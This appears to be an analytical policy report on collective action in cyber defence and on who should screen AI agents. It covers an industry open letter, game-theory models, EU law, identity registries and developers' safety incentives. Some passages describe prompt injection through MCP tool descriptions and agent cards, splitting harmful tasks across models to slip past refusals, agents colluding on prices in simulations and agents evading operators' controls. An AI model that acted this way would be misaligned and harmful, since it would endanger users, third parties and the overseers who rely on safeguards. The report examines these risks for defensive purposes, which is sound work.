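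### An open letter that names no amounts

On 27 August 2026 OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Its first signatories included more than 100 companies and organisations, among them Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, several large banks and many security companies. The letter warns that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread within months and calls on four groups to act.

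| Group | What the letter asks it to do |
|---|---|
| Every organisation | Make security an urgent priority for its leaders, fix the worst weaknesses and buy more secure products |
| Security companies and technology partners | Test defences against advanced AI, help critical infrastructure use AI tools and share information about threats |
| Governments | Coordinate the response, fund defence for essential services that can't afford it, widen access to defensive AI and impose costs on attackers |
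| Frontier developers | Provide model access, "significant funding", training and practical help, and make AI agents traceable |

Organisations that fix their own weaknesses get much of the benefit themselves, so the free-rider problem is worse for the funding and practical help that the letter asks of governments and frontier developers. The letter is vague about both. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* notes that the signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and named no investments. According to TechInformed, the letter does not say which signatories will provide the resources or when. Nobody can therefore accuse a signatory of failing to pay its share. The letter does not even commit each company to pay if all the others do.

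The letter mentions open-source maintainers only once, as people frontier developers should share tools, advice and threat assessments with. Its request for funding prioritises critical infrastructure such as hospitals and water utilities. These organisations need help, but they also run open-source software, and money spent at one hospital won't fix a component that thousands of others use.

Engadget's *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter* calls the letter half-baked and disingenuous because the companies behind it helped create the danger, and says it reads like a commercial for AI-powered protection. Many signatories do sell such protection, and TechInformed reports that one of them, 1Password, used the occasion to point to its own products. Engadget concedes that much of the advice is sensible, and the signatories' commercial interest doesn't make it wrong.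 But that interest is a reason to be wary when they recommend contributing to shared defence by buying what they sell.

EHO Musings' *Collective Defense* (2026) objects to the remedy itself, arguing that defenders will never fix bugs faster than attackers can find them, so they should limit what compromised software can do. For example, an agent that reads a company's email could be blocked from sending data to unknown addresses, even after an attacker had manipulated it. The letter does recommend giving systems no more access than they need, but the blog proposes controls that check each action before an agent carries it out. Such controls would also be easier to fund, because they mostly protect the company that installs them. Making them work across companies' systems would still require common standards, which are a public good.

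The letter's effect on funding is harder to establish. In a later pledge, members of OpenSSF's governing board called for more support for package registries, the sites from which developers download open-source components. ITPro's *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries* reports that registries serve trillions of downloads a year, while many still rely on donated credits and teams of two or three people. GitHub, Google, IBM and Microsoft signed the pledge, but it sets no prices or terms. In November OpenSSF (2026) announced new members, which pay fees, but there is no sign that the letter led them to join. Neither announcement gives a sum that can be credited to the letter. No such figure was public by December 2026, though signatories may have paid without announcing it.

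The registries have a better chance of raising money than most maintainers. They can sell faster downloads, support and guaranteed service to heavy commercial users while individuals still download for free. Maintainers can sell their time too, but they can't withhold the code from users who don't pay.

### A model of unequal access to AI defence

If money and model access are limited, who should get them first? *Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which strong AI defence is expensive. Each defender chooses between strong and basic protection, and each attacker decides whether to attack.

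A defender under attack receives *p* × *B* − *C* − (1 − *p*) × *W*. Here *p* is the probability that the defence holds, *B* is the benefit of staying secure, *C* is the cost of the defence and *W* is the loss from a successful attack. A defender whom nobody attacks receives *B* − *C*. An attack costs the attacker something whether or not it succeeds, and costs more against a strong defence. The paper's main example gives these payoffs:

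| Defence | Defender's payoff if attacked | Attacker's payoff from attacking | Defender's payoff if not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.165 | −0.508 | 0.34 |
| Basic | 0.188 | 0.300 | 0.35 |

Basic defence gives a defender a slightly higher payoff in both situations, but attackers profit only from attacking basic defences. If all defenders chose strong defence, the attacks would stop and each defender's payoff would be 0.34, compared with 0.188 if they all chose basic defence and the attacks continued. Strong defence helps mainly by deterring attackers, which one defender can't do alone.

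Each player in the model occasionally compares its payoff with another player's and may copy that player's strategy, rather than working out the best one itself. If the other player's payoff is higher by *d*, the probability of copying is 1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)), where β measures how strongly payoffs influence the decision. When β is zero, the probability is one half whatever the payoffs. As β rises, the 100 defenders settle into basic defence under constant attack.

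Bashir and colleagues then add committed defenders, who always choose strong defence and whom others may copy. These represent government agencies, security vendors and regulated companies. As few as three can spread strong defence widely. But strong defence still has a slightly lower payoff, so a small committed group cannot reliably keep the population secure when players are highly sensitive to payoffs. About six committed defenders are enough if a subsidy covers their full cost.

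The 6% figure depends on a questionable assumption, so a small budget may not be enough. The model spreads the subsidy over the whole population and adds the result to the payoff that others see for strong defence. With six subsidised defenders, that adds 6% of the 0.41 cost of strong defence, or 0.025, which just exceeds the payoff gap of 0.022 between the two defences under attack. Five would add only 0.021. If strong defence cost 0.50, the same calculation would require 23 subsidised defenders.

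Defenders who copy the subsidised ones do not receive the subsidy, so under attack they end up slightly worse off than if they had kept basic defence. A small company that checked its own costs would notice this and might not follow. The model is therefore more informative about organisations that imitate respected peers than about those that calculate their own costs.

Bashir and colleagues also ran 10,000 games with randomly chosen values. The average rate of successful attacks was 13.4% without committed defenders, 10.8% with six and 8.8% with six who were subsidised. These differences are in the same direction as in the main example, but results varied so much from game to game that the averages are a poor guide to any particular case.

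The paper concludes that subsidies also make defenders better off. With ten committed defenders, the average defender's payoff rises from 0.274 without a subsidy to 0.315 with one. But the subsidy pays 0.41 to a tenth of the defenders, so it costs 0.041 per defender, exactly as much as the average payoff rises. Once taxpayers' costs are included, the subsidy brings no net gain over ten defenders who commit at their own expense. It may still be worthwhile if nobody would commit without it.

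The model also does not establish the paper's claim that subsidising defenders works better than penalising attackers. Bashir and colleagues never compare the two at equal cost, and in a simpler version of the game, attacks stop once they become expensive enough. They acknowledge that the attackers in their model are all alike and never adapt, and that they leave out most of the practical difficulties of running a subsidy.

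One useful test from the model is whether a defender-access programme changes what the recipient does. Project Glasswing's large participants would probably have paid for strong defence anyway. A water utility or a small open-source project might not have, so the same access could achieve more there if somebody also paid for staff to use it.

### What the EU will require of manufacturers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 makes companies that sell products containing software responsible for the security of those products. Manufacturers must check the components they use, including open-source ones, and fix vulnerabilities for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report it to the maintainer and share any fix it has written.

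Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products. Most other duties, including those on components, apply from 11 December 2027. Fines for the most serious violations can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The law is more lenient with open-source developers. It doesn't cover people who publish code outside commercial activity. Stewards, the law's term for organisations that provide lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use, must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some vulnerabilities and incidents, but they are exempt from the fines.

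This puts more of the cost on companies that earn money from the code, and the duty to share fixes addresses Stenberg's complaint that reports rarely include one. But manufacturers don't have to pay maintainers, and hundreds of them could report the same flaw to the same small project. Each may also wait for somebody else to write the fix, since only a company that has written one has to share it. Waiting will become risky from December 2027, when a company that sells products in Europe that contain cURL will be responsible for fixing the products' vulnerabilities, even if cURL's maintainers are on holiday. A support contract may be the cheapest way to make sure that somebody does the work.

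## Which intermediary should screen AI agents?

An infected home computer has one internet provider, but an AI agent that books flights depends on several companies: the developer of its model, the cloud host that runs it, the operators of the tools it uses to compare fares or make payments, and the travel firm that assembled it. The airline's website then handles whatever the agent sends. Any of these companies might notice a problem, and each can hope that another will deal with it.

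*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots because agents act on third parties, for example by making phone calls or buying goods online, whereas chatbots only talk to their users. An agent can work from incomplete instructions, so nobody can list in advance everything it might do.

### What agents would need to share

Better training can make an agent safer, but a website cannot tell what training a visiting agent received. Chan and colleagues therefore propose "agent infrastructure", meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how they deal with others. They compare it to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer in ways that driver training cannot.

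An identifier would link an agent to a person or company that can answer for it, as a licence plate links a car to its owner. It need not make the owner's name public. A permission record would state whom the agent acts for, what it may do and when its authority ends. A log would record what the agent did. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) calls for such records to show how authority passed from one agent to another, so that investigators can trace who allowed what. An incident channel would let people, websites or other agents report harm to someone who can stop it.

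Some infrastructure is useful even to a company that adopts it alone, such as a system for undoing its agents' mistakes. But an agent identifier is useless until websites recognise it, and a channel for reporting incidents needs people to read the reports.

### Three obstacles

Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, describe three obstacles to getting companies to adopt such infrastructure. One is the free-rider problem, since most of the benefit of monitoring agents carefully goes to others. The paper also cites simulated markets in which AI agents drifted into collusive pricing. Instructing the agents to behave had no measurable effect, whereas rules that a separate program enforced with penalties reduced the collusion. A simulated market is very different from a company's security budget, but the result is a reason not to rely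 on good intentions.

Another obstacle is that agents' security may depend on the weakest link. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A tool server provides the tools and a description of each for the agent to read. If somebody hides malicious instructions in a description, every agent that connects to the server may follow them. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues infer that compliance by the major companies would not be enough, and that voluntary frameworks are unlikely to give adequate protection.

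Security depends on the weakest operator in some attacks but not all. Suppose an agent uses 20 tool servers, and each has an independent 1% chance of being controlled by an attacker. The chance that at least one is compromised is 18%. If ten of the operators halve their risk, it falls to 14%, so careful operators help even when the others do nothing. But an attacker who can test all 20 servers will choose the weakest, and improving the others then makes no difference. Floods of unwanted agent traffic are closer to a case where protection depends on everyone's combined effort. A few large companies could do a lot to reduce them, as with infected computers, more than half of which were on the networks of 50 internet providers.

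The remaining obstacle is that no single party sees enough to design the defence. Developers see their own models but not what customers build with them. Deploying firms see their own systems but not the other agents those systems will encounter, and regulators see neither the models nor the systems in enough detail. Attackers can exploit these gaps. In research that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe, an attacker gave the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker, more permissive model. Neither model could have done the harm alone. If the models belong to different developers, each developer sees only part of the attack, and money will not help unless they also compare records, which would expose information about their customers.

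### Five candidates

The table compares five companies that could do for AI agents what internet providers do for infected computers. The entries are judgements based on each company's position, not measurements.

| Intermediary | What it can see | What it can stop | Main cost of screening | Whom it would wrongly block | Could customers leave for a laxer rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Requests and answers on its own service, across many customers | A single answer, or a customer's access | Checks on every request, and staff to review doubtful ones | People whose legitimate work resembles an attack, such as security researchers | Yes, or they could run a model themselves |
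| Cloud host | Accounts, traffic and computing load, but rarely what the work means | A machine, a connection or an account | Low for traffic, high for inspecting customers' work | Everyone who relies on the same account | Yes, though moving is slow |
| Operator of a tool server | Requests to its own tool | A single action, or an agent's access to the tool | Low per request, but every operator has to set up its own checks | Agents with unusual but permitted requests | Easily, if others offer the same tool |
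| Deploying firm | The agent's task, permissions and actions | Any action before the agent takes it | Logging, testing and staff time | Its own staff and customers | Consumers could; employees mostly could not |
| Receiving website | Visits to its own pages, and the customer's account history | A login, booking or purchase | Checks on every visit, and lost sales | Everyone who uses the same agent | Yes, to a shop that admits their agent |

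Of the intermediaries in the table, only a developer that runs its own model can see the same malicious instruction reach many customers at once. But it has to guess the purpose of a request from its text. A request to find flaws in cURL looks much the same whether it comes from a company that will report them or from a criminal. A strict developer will turn some defenders away, and other customers will leave because the checks are a nuisance.

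The cloud host can act fast but not selectively. Disconnecting a machine stops everything that runs on it, much as a provider without a walled garden could only cut off the whole household. Cloud companies already share some security duties with their customers. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA on protecting tokens, the digital passes that admit people and programs to online services. Under this guidance, the cloud company protects the keys that make tokens genuine, the customer decides who gets access, and both help to cancel stolen tokens. A similar division for agents would let the host respond to incidents without having to read its customers' work.

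A tool operator can be more precise, for example by refusing one payment while allowing the rest. But it sees only what happens at its own tool. An agent that reads a confidential file and then sends an email may be stealing the file, even if each action is permitted on its own. The operator may also have planted the malicious instructions itself.

The deploying firm knows what the agent is meant to do. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe an experiment with travel-planning assistants in which three filters checked incoming messages, the personal data the assistant could use and the actions it proposed. Leaks of private data fell from 70% to under 2%, and attacks that deleted calendar entries fell from 45% to zero, while the assistant could still do its job. Attackers who had time to study the filters might do better, but the results suggest that a deploying firm can prevent a lot of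 harm, and much of the benefit goes to its own customers.

Firms that deploy agents have less reason to look for harm to strangers, and they may neglect even their own protection. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* quotes NIST's warning that early users of agents are putting features and immediate value ahead of security. Making an employee approve every action would not help much, because NIST expects people who receive too many requests to start approving them without reading them, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*.

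Websites suffer most of the harm when agents misbehave, so they need the least persuading to screen them. But they struggle to tell users apart. The internet security company Cloudflare gives the example of Ezra, a human assistant who runs errands for four clients. If a bank catches one client guessing passwords through Ezra, it can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* explains that many people's requests likewise reach a website through a single agent and look identical.

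Airlines have made different choices. United said in November 2026 that it would block unauthorised outside agents after unintended purchases, account changes and misuse of its loyalty scheme, according to Biometric Update's *Indicio*. Delta lets agents book through customers' accounts and holds the customers responsible. If many travellers come to rely on agents, United will lose bookings under its policy, and it may have to relax the ban or find a way to admit some agents.

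The deploying firm is usually the best candidate to screen for honest mistakes and hijacked agents. It is likely to be the least-cost avoider because it can compare each action with the task and prevent the harm before anyone else is involved. When a consumer uses a ready-made agent, the company that supplies it is in this position.

But sometimes the deployer is the attacker, so nobody should expect it to screen itself. The model developer is then best placed to recognise the misuse, particularly if the attacker repeats it from several accounts. The host can shut the operation down. The website is a necessary last defence, but it has the least information about where an agent came from and locks out many innocent users for each attacker it stops.

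### How far the comparison with internet providers goes

A government could negotiate with the main model developers and cloud hosts because there are few of them, as there were few internet providers. There are too many companies building agents for that approach to work. Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents has more than 800 entries and receives about 50 applications a week.

The victims are often strangers to the agent's operator and the model's developer too. In 2026, Spain's data protection agency received its first report of a personal data breach attributed to an AI agent. The agent allegedly found a weakness that let it log in, then others that let it alter personal data and open invoices, according to Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue*. The people named on those invoices had no contract with either one that would have let them demand better security.

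An agent's action is harder to interpret than a flood of spam. Biometric Update reports a hypothetical case from a webinar by Indicio, a company that sells digital credentials. A traveller's agent redeems 120,000 of her air miles without her permission. The airline would see the same redemption whether her husband had asked the agent about a flight or somebody had hijacked her account.

When attacks are rare, even an accurate screen mostly flags harmless tasks. Suppose one in 10,000 agent tasks is malicious, and a screen catches 90% of those but also flags 0.5% of harmless tasks. In a million tasks, it catches 90 attacks and flags about 5,000 harmless tasks, or about 56 for each attack caught. If each human review costs $5, reviewing the flagged tasks costs about $280 per attack caught. These figures are invented, but they show why a company might prefer to limit what agents can do rather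 than guess which tasks are malicious.

Some agents also have no model provider who could screen them. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with a suitable computer can run it privately. Foundation for American Innovation's *Polluting the Agentic Commons* (2023) describes hypothetical "mal-bots" that run unnoticed on thousands of home computers and harass a victim long after the person who released them wants to stop. Screening by developers would not stop such agents, but they still need an internet connection and a target, so internet providers, tool operators and websites could act. Strict screening by developers would also make open-weight models more attractive to attackers, which limits what a rule for developers alone can achieve.

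The intermediary may also have built the source of the harm, since a model developer trained the model that an attacker misuses or hijacks, whereas an internet provider did not write the worm on its customer's computer. This strengthens the case for making the developer contribute. The developer can also change the model for every customer at once, a remedy that internet providers never had. But a report of a dangerous agent may embarrass the company that made it, whereas a report of an infected customer did not embarrass an internet provider much. An incident channel that depends on developers' own reports will therefore probably miss some of the worst cases.

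Internet providers also had records of which customer was using an IP address. Websites have no equivalent for agents, and much of the work on standards aims to create one.

### The start-up problem of identity registries

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes one way for agents to identify themselves. An agent's operator creates a pair of digital keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website uses the published key to check the signature. An impostor without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature.

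Signatures avoid one of the problems with forged network addresses. A victim of forged packets has to rely on the sender's network to filter them, but a website can check signatures itself and benefits from doing so. But a signature does not show that the agent is harmless or which of its users made the request. For that, a website would need a registry it trusts to vouch for operators and remove those that cause trouble.

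Registries are hard to start. Suppose registration costs an operator 10 a year and is worth 0.1 for every website that checks it. Checking costs a website 20 a year and is worth 0.5 for every registered agent. An operator will register only if more than 100 websites check, and a website will check only if more than 40 agents have registered, so no one has a reason to go first. Yet if 200 agents were registered and 500 websites checked, each operator would be 40 a year better off and each website 80.

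A subsidy could get the registry started, as in the luggage example. Covering the costs of 41 operators would take 410, and it would then be worthwhile for websites to start checking. A large company could start the registry without a subsidy. If a security company switched on checking for 150 of its client websites, registration would be worth 15 to each operator, and they would sign up.

But whoever solves the start-up problem may then control access to the market. Once 500 websites check, an operator is 40 better off registered than unregistered, so the registry could charge almost that much. It could also ruin an operator by removing it from the list. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues see the same dilemma, in which nobody wants to be first without a central authority, but a central authority becomes a chokepoint. Indicio adds that the company behind a central list would see every booking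 an agent made and could charge for each check, and that if the list failed, its agents would be stranded. Indicio sells an alternative, but its objections are still reasonable.

Even a well-run registry may harm privacy, because an agent that shows the same key everywhere lets websites track its user. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that lets a website distinguish wanted from unwanted agents, and limit how many requests they make, without tying a request to a particular sender. This would protect innocent users but presumably make it harder to find the sender after an attack. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold people's identities and release them only to authorised parties, for example for legal action. The intermediary would then be a tempting target for attackers.

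Cloudflare has proposed Trusted Agent Delegation with Tools for Humanity, which verifies that online users are real people. Websites would require more or less identification depending on the situation, and agents would build up reputations. The proposal might spare Ezra's other clients, but both companies would gain business if websites adopted it. That gives them a useful incentive to get the system started, but it is also a good reason for others to help write the rules.

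### Public, industry or shared provision

Chan, in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, argues for leaving most of the work to industry. Users prefer agents they can control, so companies have reason to offer spending limits and ways to undo mistakes. Agents are also more useful if websites admit them, so companies and websites both have reason to agree on identifiers. Private companies promoted encrypted web connections, although many users never asked for them.

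Chan thinks the market is weaker where a risk builds up across many companies. If several businesses manage their inventory with agents from the same AI company, an attacker could hijack all of those agents by hiding one malicious instruction on a supplier's website. A business choosing an agent has little reason to consider how its choice adds to this risk. Companies could reduce the risk by pooling data on agents' behaviour, or by agreeing on "circuit breakers" that restrict agents in an emergency. Finance has both kinds of safeguard, but the United States created its council for monitoring financial risks only after the 2008 crisis, and regulators standardised circuit breakers on stock exchanges only after the 1987 crash.

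A public registry would have no agents of its own to favour, and a government could require companies to use it. But many people would not want the state to know which websites their agents visit. Chan adds that governments may lack the technical skill to run one. He thinks a government is clearly needed only to let others verify official identity documents. For other tasks, he recommends watching for problems and taking stronger measures if there is evidence of them.

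Identifiers seem best suited to shared provision, in which standards bodies agree on an open format, several companies run registries and governments confirm official identities. An operator that one registry rejects unfairly could then go to another, but so could one rejected for good reason. A careless registry might attract the worst agents, much as bulletproof hosts attract criminals, and websites would have to be willing to stop trusting it even if some of its members were honest.

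The case for a single public body is stronger for incident reports. Their value comes from combining what different companies have seen, and a company may be reluctant to report its own failures to a competitor. The Dutch clearing house for infected computers worked on a similar principle, though industry ran it.

### What standards bodies and governments have done

By late 2026, work on identifying agents was well ahead of work on dealing with the harm they do. This is roughly what we would expect from Chan's account of private incentives, since identification helps companies sell agents and protect websites.

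MCP now belongs to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. Google has also given the Linux Foundation Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents find one another and delegate tasks. MCP has required a standard method of authentication since June 2025, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say that adoption remains inconsistent. They also point out that neither protocol provides reliable audit records or enforceable limits on what agents do. In Agent2Agent, each agent publishes a "card" describing its abilities. Other agents treat the card as trustworthy, so an attacker can hide instructions in it.

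The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted Meunier and Major's proposal as a working-group draft in September 2026. A related IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), defines a card listing an agent's identity, purpose, keys and expected request rate. The registry is a public list of the fields a card may contain, and it does not certify agents. Flanagan reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that the IETF's San Francisco meeting included a session on tracing what agents do on others' behalf.

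Many other organisations are working on standards for AI, but Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication than one might expect between the IETF and W3C, the web's main standards body. Industry groups have also contributed, including the Coalition for Secure AI, which published *Agentic Identity and Access Management*, a guide to managing agents' identities and access, in March 2026.

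In the United States, NIST asked for advice in February through *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) and received more than 600 responses. In October it published ten principles. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, each agent should have its own identity that others can trace to whoever launched it, minimal and temporary access, and a log it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology and standards do not yet meet all ten principles, and a practical guide with worked examples is still to come. One of its officials, quoted in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, said standards are normally much more mature before NIST starts this kind of work.

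The main American step on AI incidents is a set of ten practices from NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they describe how developers can detect and contain agents that get around their operators' controls, and recommend notifying the government. The practices are voluntary and cover incidents during training and evaluation, so they give an airline or a bank no way to report someone else's agent.

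Singapore published a framework for AI agents in January 2026. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call it the only one to acknowledge the risks of agents interacting with one another, but it is voluntary. The EU's AI Act is binding, but it does not mention those risks and places its duties for general-purpose AI on model makers.

The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has set up a group on trust and identity for people and agents, and scheduled its first in-person meeting for 30 November. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that, at a joint webinar that month, a World Bank specialist assessed what a government service can currently establish about a visiting agent. She rated the ability to identify the person who approves an action as strong, the ability to show whom the agent represents as partial, and proof that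 someone may act for a company as weak. A way to confirm that a particular action is within the agent's authority was still "to be built".

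## AI developers' own safety work: what markets and pledges deliver

Standards for identifying agents have advanced partly because identification helps companies sell agents. The same incentive affects the safety work of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of this work makes a model easier to sell, but much of the rest protects people who will never pay the developer.

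### Safety that customers pay for

A bank will not keep paying for a chatbot that insults its customers or invents the terms of a loan. A developer that fixes such faults wins business, so it needs no rule or pledge to make it look for them. But customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, expect most buyers to know little about the risks of a complex model. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor strategy for buyers if the first failure may be catastrophic.

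The market also neglects harm to people who aren't customers. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, give the example of a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. Faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the people in the car, but the driver has a personal reason to want good ones. A criminal who uses a model to write malware has no such reason to want a safer model.

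Safety work that also benefits others, such as published research, is harder to fund. If a company published the attacks that got past its safeguards, it would help competitors train their own models. Caution can cost even more. If a developer holds back a model for two months to find out whether it could help attackers break into hospitals, the hospitals benefit, but the developer loses sales and perhaps its lead.

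A company that enters a market late can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, so delay is not always a sacrifice. But where being first is valuable, a developer that cuts testing gains on its rivals, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. In the worst case, winning is barely worth the risk even for the winner. Askell and colleagues think drug companies avoid such a race mainly because regulation, liability and market pressure already make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

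In March 2023, an open letter asked AI developers to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, the philosopher Tim Juvshik points out that companies that ignored the pause could get ahead and still benefit from their competitors' caution.

### One provider and its competing clients

Many companies build products on a model that another company trained, so the developer and the company using the model have to divide the safety work. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that offers its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The chatbot saves an agency money but sometimes causes an accident, such as by giving a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency then loses reputation or pays a fine. The provider doesn't bear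 these losses directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains separately with the provider over the fee. Next, each firm decides how much safety training to add with its own data. Finally, the firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells is *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β, where *n* is the amount of safety data the provider uses, *k* is the amount the firm adds, and *a* is the cost that would remain with perfect training. The parameter *b* determines how much insufficient training adds to the cost, and β determines how quickly accidents fall as data is added. Because ρ is less than 1, the provider's general data is less useful to a firm such as a travel agency than the firm's own data.

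In an invented example, there are ten firms, ρ is ½, β is 1, and a unit of data costs 1. Each firm wants a safety level of 10. Its level is *k* + √*n*, where *k* is what the firm adds itself and *n* is the number of units of data the provider chooses. The provider charges a flat fee, and bargaining gives it half of what its work saves the firms. It does best by choosing 6.25 units, which contribute 2.5 to every firm's safety level. Each firm adds the remaining 7.5 itself.

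If the provider used 25 units instead, it would spend 18.75 more, but the ten firms would save 25 between them. The provider doesn't do this because it would get only half of those savings, 12.5. The firms could all gain by paying it more for the extra work. But each bargains alone, after the provider has trained the model, and a firm that refuses to pay extra gets the same model as the others. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem. cURL's users are in a similar position, since they would benefit from a security review that none of them will buy alone.

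In this example, the provider's underinvestment makes safety more expensive but doesn't reduce it, because the firms make up the difference. When the provider does enough that its clients add nothing, nobody makes up for its underinvestment, which can leave the product less safe.

The clients themselves may aim for more safety than would maximise their industry's profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its competitors. Those sales are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole, because other agencies lose them. For ten firms whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that lower costs are worth four times as much to a single firm as to the industry. Each firm then aims for a safety level of 10, although 5 would maximise their combined profit.

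This doesn't mean that the public gets too much safety, because industry profit leaves out what customers gain from cheaper products and any harm from accidents that the firms don't pay for. Tsoy finds that more competition can raise or lower total investment in safety, since it gives firms a reason to outdo one another but also reduces the profits that make safety worth paying for.

### What a minimum standard changes

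Tsoy considers a minimum standard for the finished product and another for the provider's model. The table applies both to the example, excluding enforcement costs. The provider gets one unit of data free, so using 25 units costs it 24.

| Rule | Provider spends | Each firm spends | All eleven spend | Safety level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.25 | 7.5 | 80.25 | 10 |
| Products must reach level 12 | 5.25 | 9.5 | 100.25 | 12 |
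| Provider must use 25 units | 24 | 5 | 74 | 10 |
| Provider must use 144 units | 143 | 0 | 143 | 12 |
| Products must reach 12 and provider must use 25 units | 24 | 7 | 94 | 12 |

A standard for products has no effect unless it requires more than firms would do anyway. A moderate standard for the provider saves money but doesn't make the products safer, because the firms cut back their own training. The provider also ends up worse off, because it pays for all the extra work but recovers only half of the savings in fees. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy to the provider, funded partly by a tax on the companies in the market, could solve this problem. In the example, combining the two standards is the cheapest way to reach level 12.

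In Tsoy's model, neither standard lowers total investment. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, weak regulation could lower it, but that model included only one client firm and represented costs differently. A very strict standard may still lead firms to do without AI or drive the provider out of the market.

Moving part of the firms' existing liability to the provider changes only the provider's fee, which rises to cover the cost. The delivery driver and employer in Lichtman and Posner's example could likewise agree between themselves who took precautions. New liability for the provider usually increases safety investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the extra cost mainly makes the model less profitable, and investment may fall.

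Tsoy's model covers errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risk. It assumes that enforcement is perfect and that firms are similar. In the model, firms consider harm to third parties only if it leads to fines or damages their reputation. The model is therefore most useful for safety work that customers already care about.

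### When rivals can cooperate

Developers may have to rely on one another to do safety work that customers don't reward. Askell and colleagues analyse two companies that can each be careful or careless. Suppose a company gets *a* if both are careful, *b* if only it is careful, *c* if only its rival is careful, and *d* if neither is. If it assigns probability *p* to its rival being careful, being careful is the better choice when *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* is greater than *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*. Each of the paper's five conditions for cooperation concerns one of these quantities.

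| Condition | In the formula | One way to bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* is high | Let outsiders see how each company works |
| Shared upside | *a* is high | Carry out joint projects that benefit everyone |
| Low exposure | *b* is not too low | Share safety solutions, so that careful work costs less |
| Low advantage | *c* is low | Penalise carelessness |
| Shared downside | *d* is low | Make the dangers of a race widely known |

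Suppose two developers each get a payoff of 6 if both delay a release for testing and 2 if neither does. One that delays alone gets 0, and one that rushes while its rival delays gets 7. Each does better by rushing, however much it trusts the other to delay. If rushing carries a penalty of 1.5, delaying becomes the better choice for a developer that thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to delay too. If shared safety tools also raise the payoff from delaying alone to 0.25, that threshold falls to one third. A combination of weak measures may therefore persuade developers to delay when trust alone would not.

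Companies find it harder to cooperate when they compete closely, because a small lapse by one can change who leads. Cooperation is easier when they deal with each other repeatedly, as internet networks do. Askell and colleagues also recommend increasing openness in small steps, so that neither side risks much at once.

Self-regulation in other industries suggests that promises need someone to enforce them. The American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and shares good practice. Askell and colleagues report that people generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. They suggest this may be because the institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions.

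### What competition law allows

Competition law limits the agreements that developers can make. Companies in a price war also face a collective-action problem, but their customers benefit from the lower prices, so the law forbids companies to agree on prices. A pact between AI developers could protect the public from a dangerous race, but it could also let the developers avoid competing.

Askell and colleagues say joint research must promote competition and comply with antitrust (competition) law. They cite the US authorities' 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The authorities withdrew them in December 2024, which left companies with less official advice on what they may do together.

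Developers should face little legal risk in sharing details of a new attack if they don't also discuss prices or product plans. An agreement to delay new models is riskier because it restricts what customers can buy. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work. Each developer may still slow down on its own, but delay is the kind of caution it has least reason to exercise alone, and the law also makes it the hardest kind to agree on.

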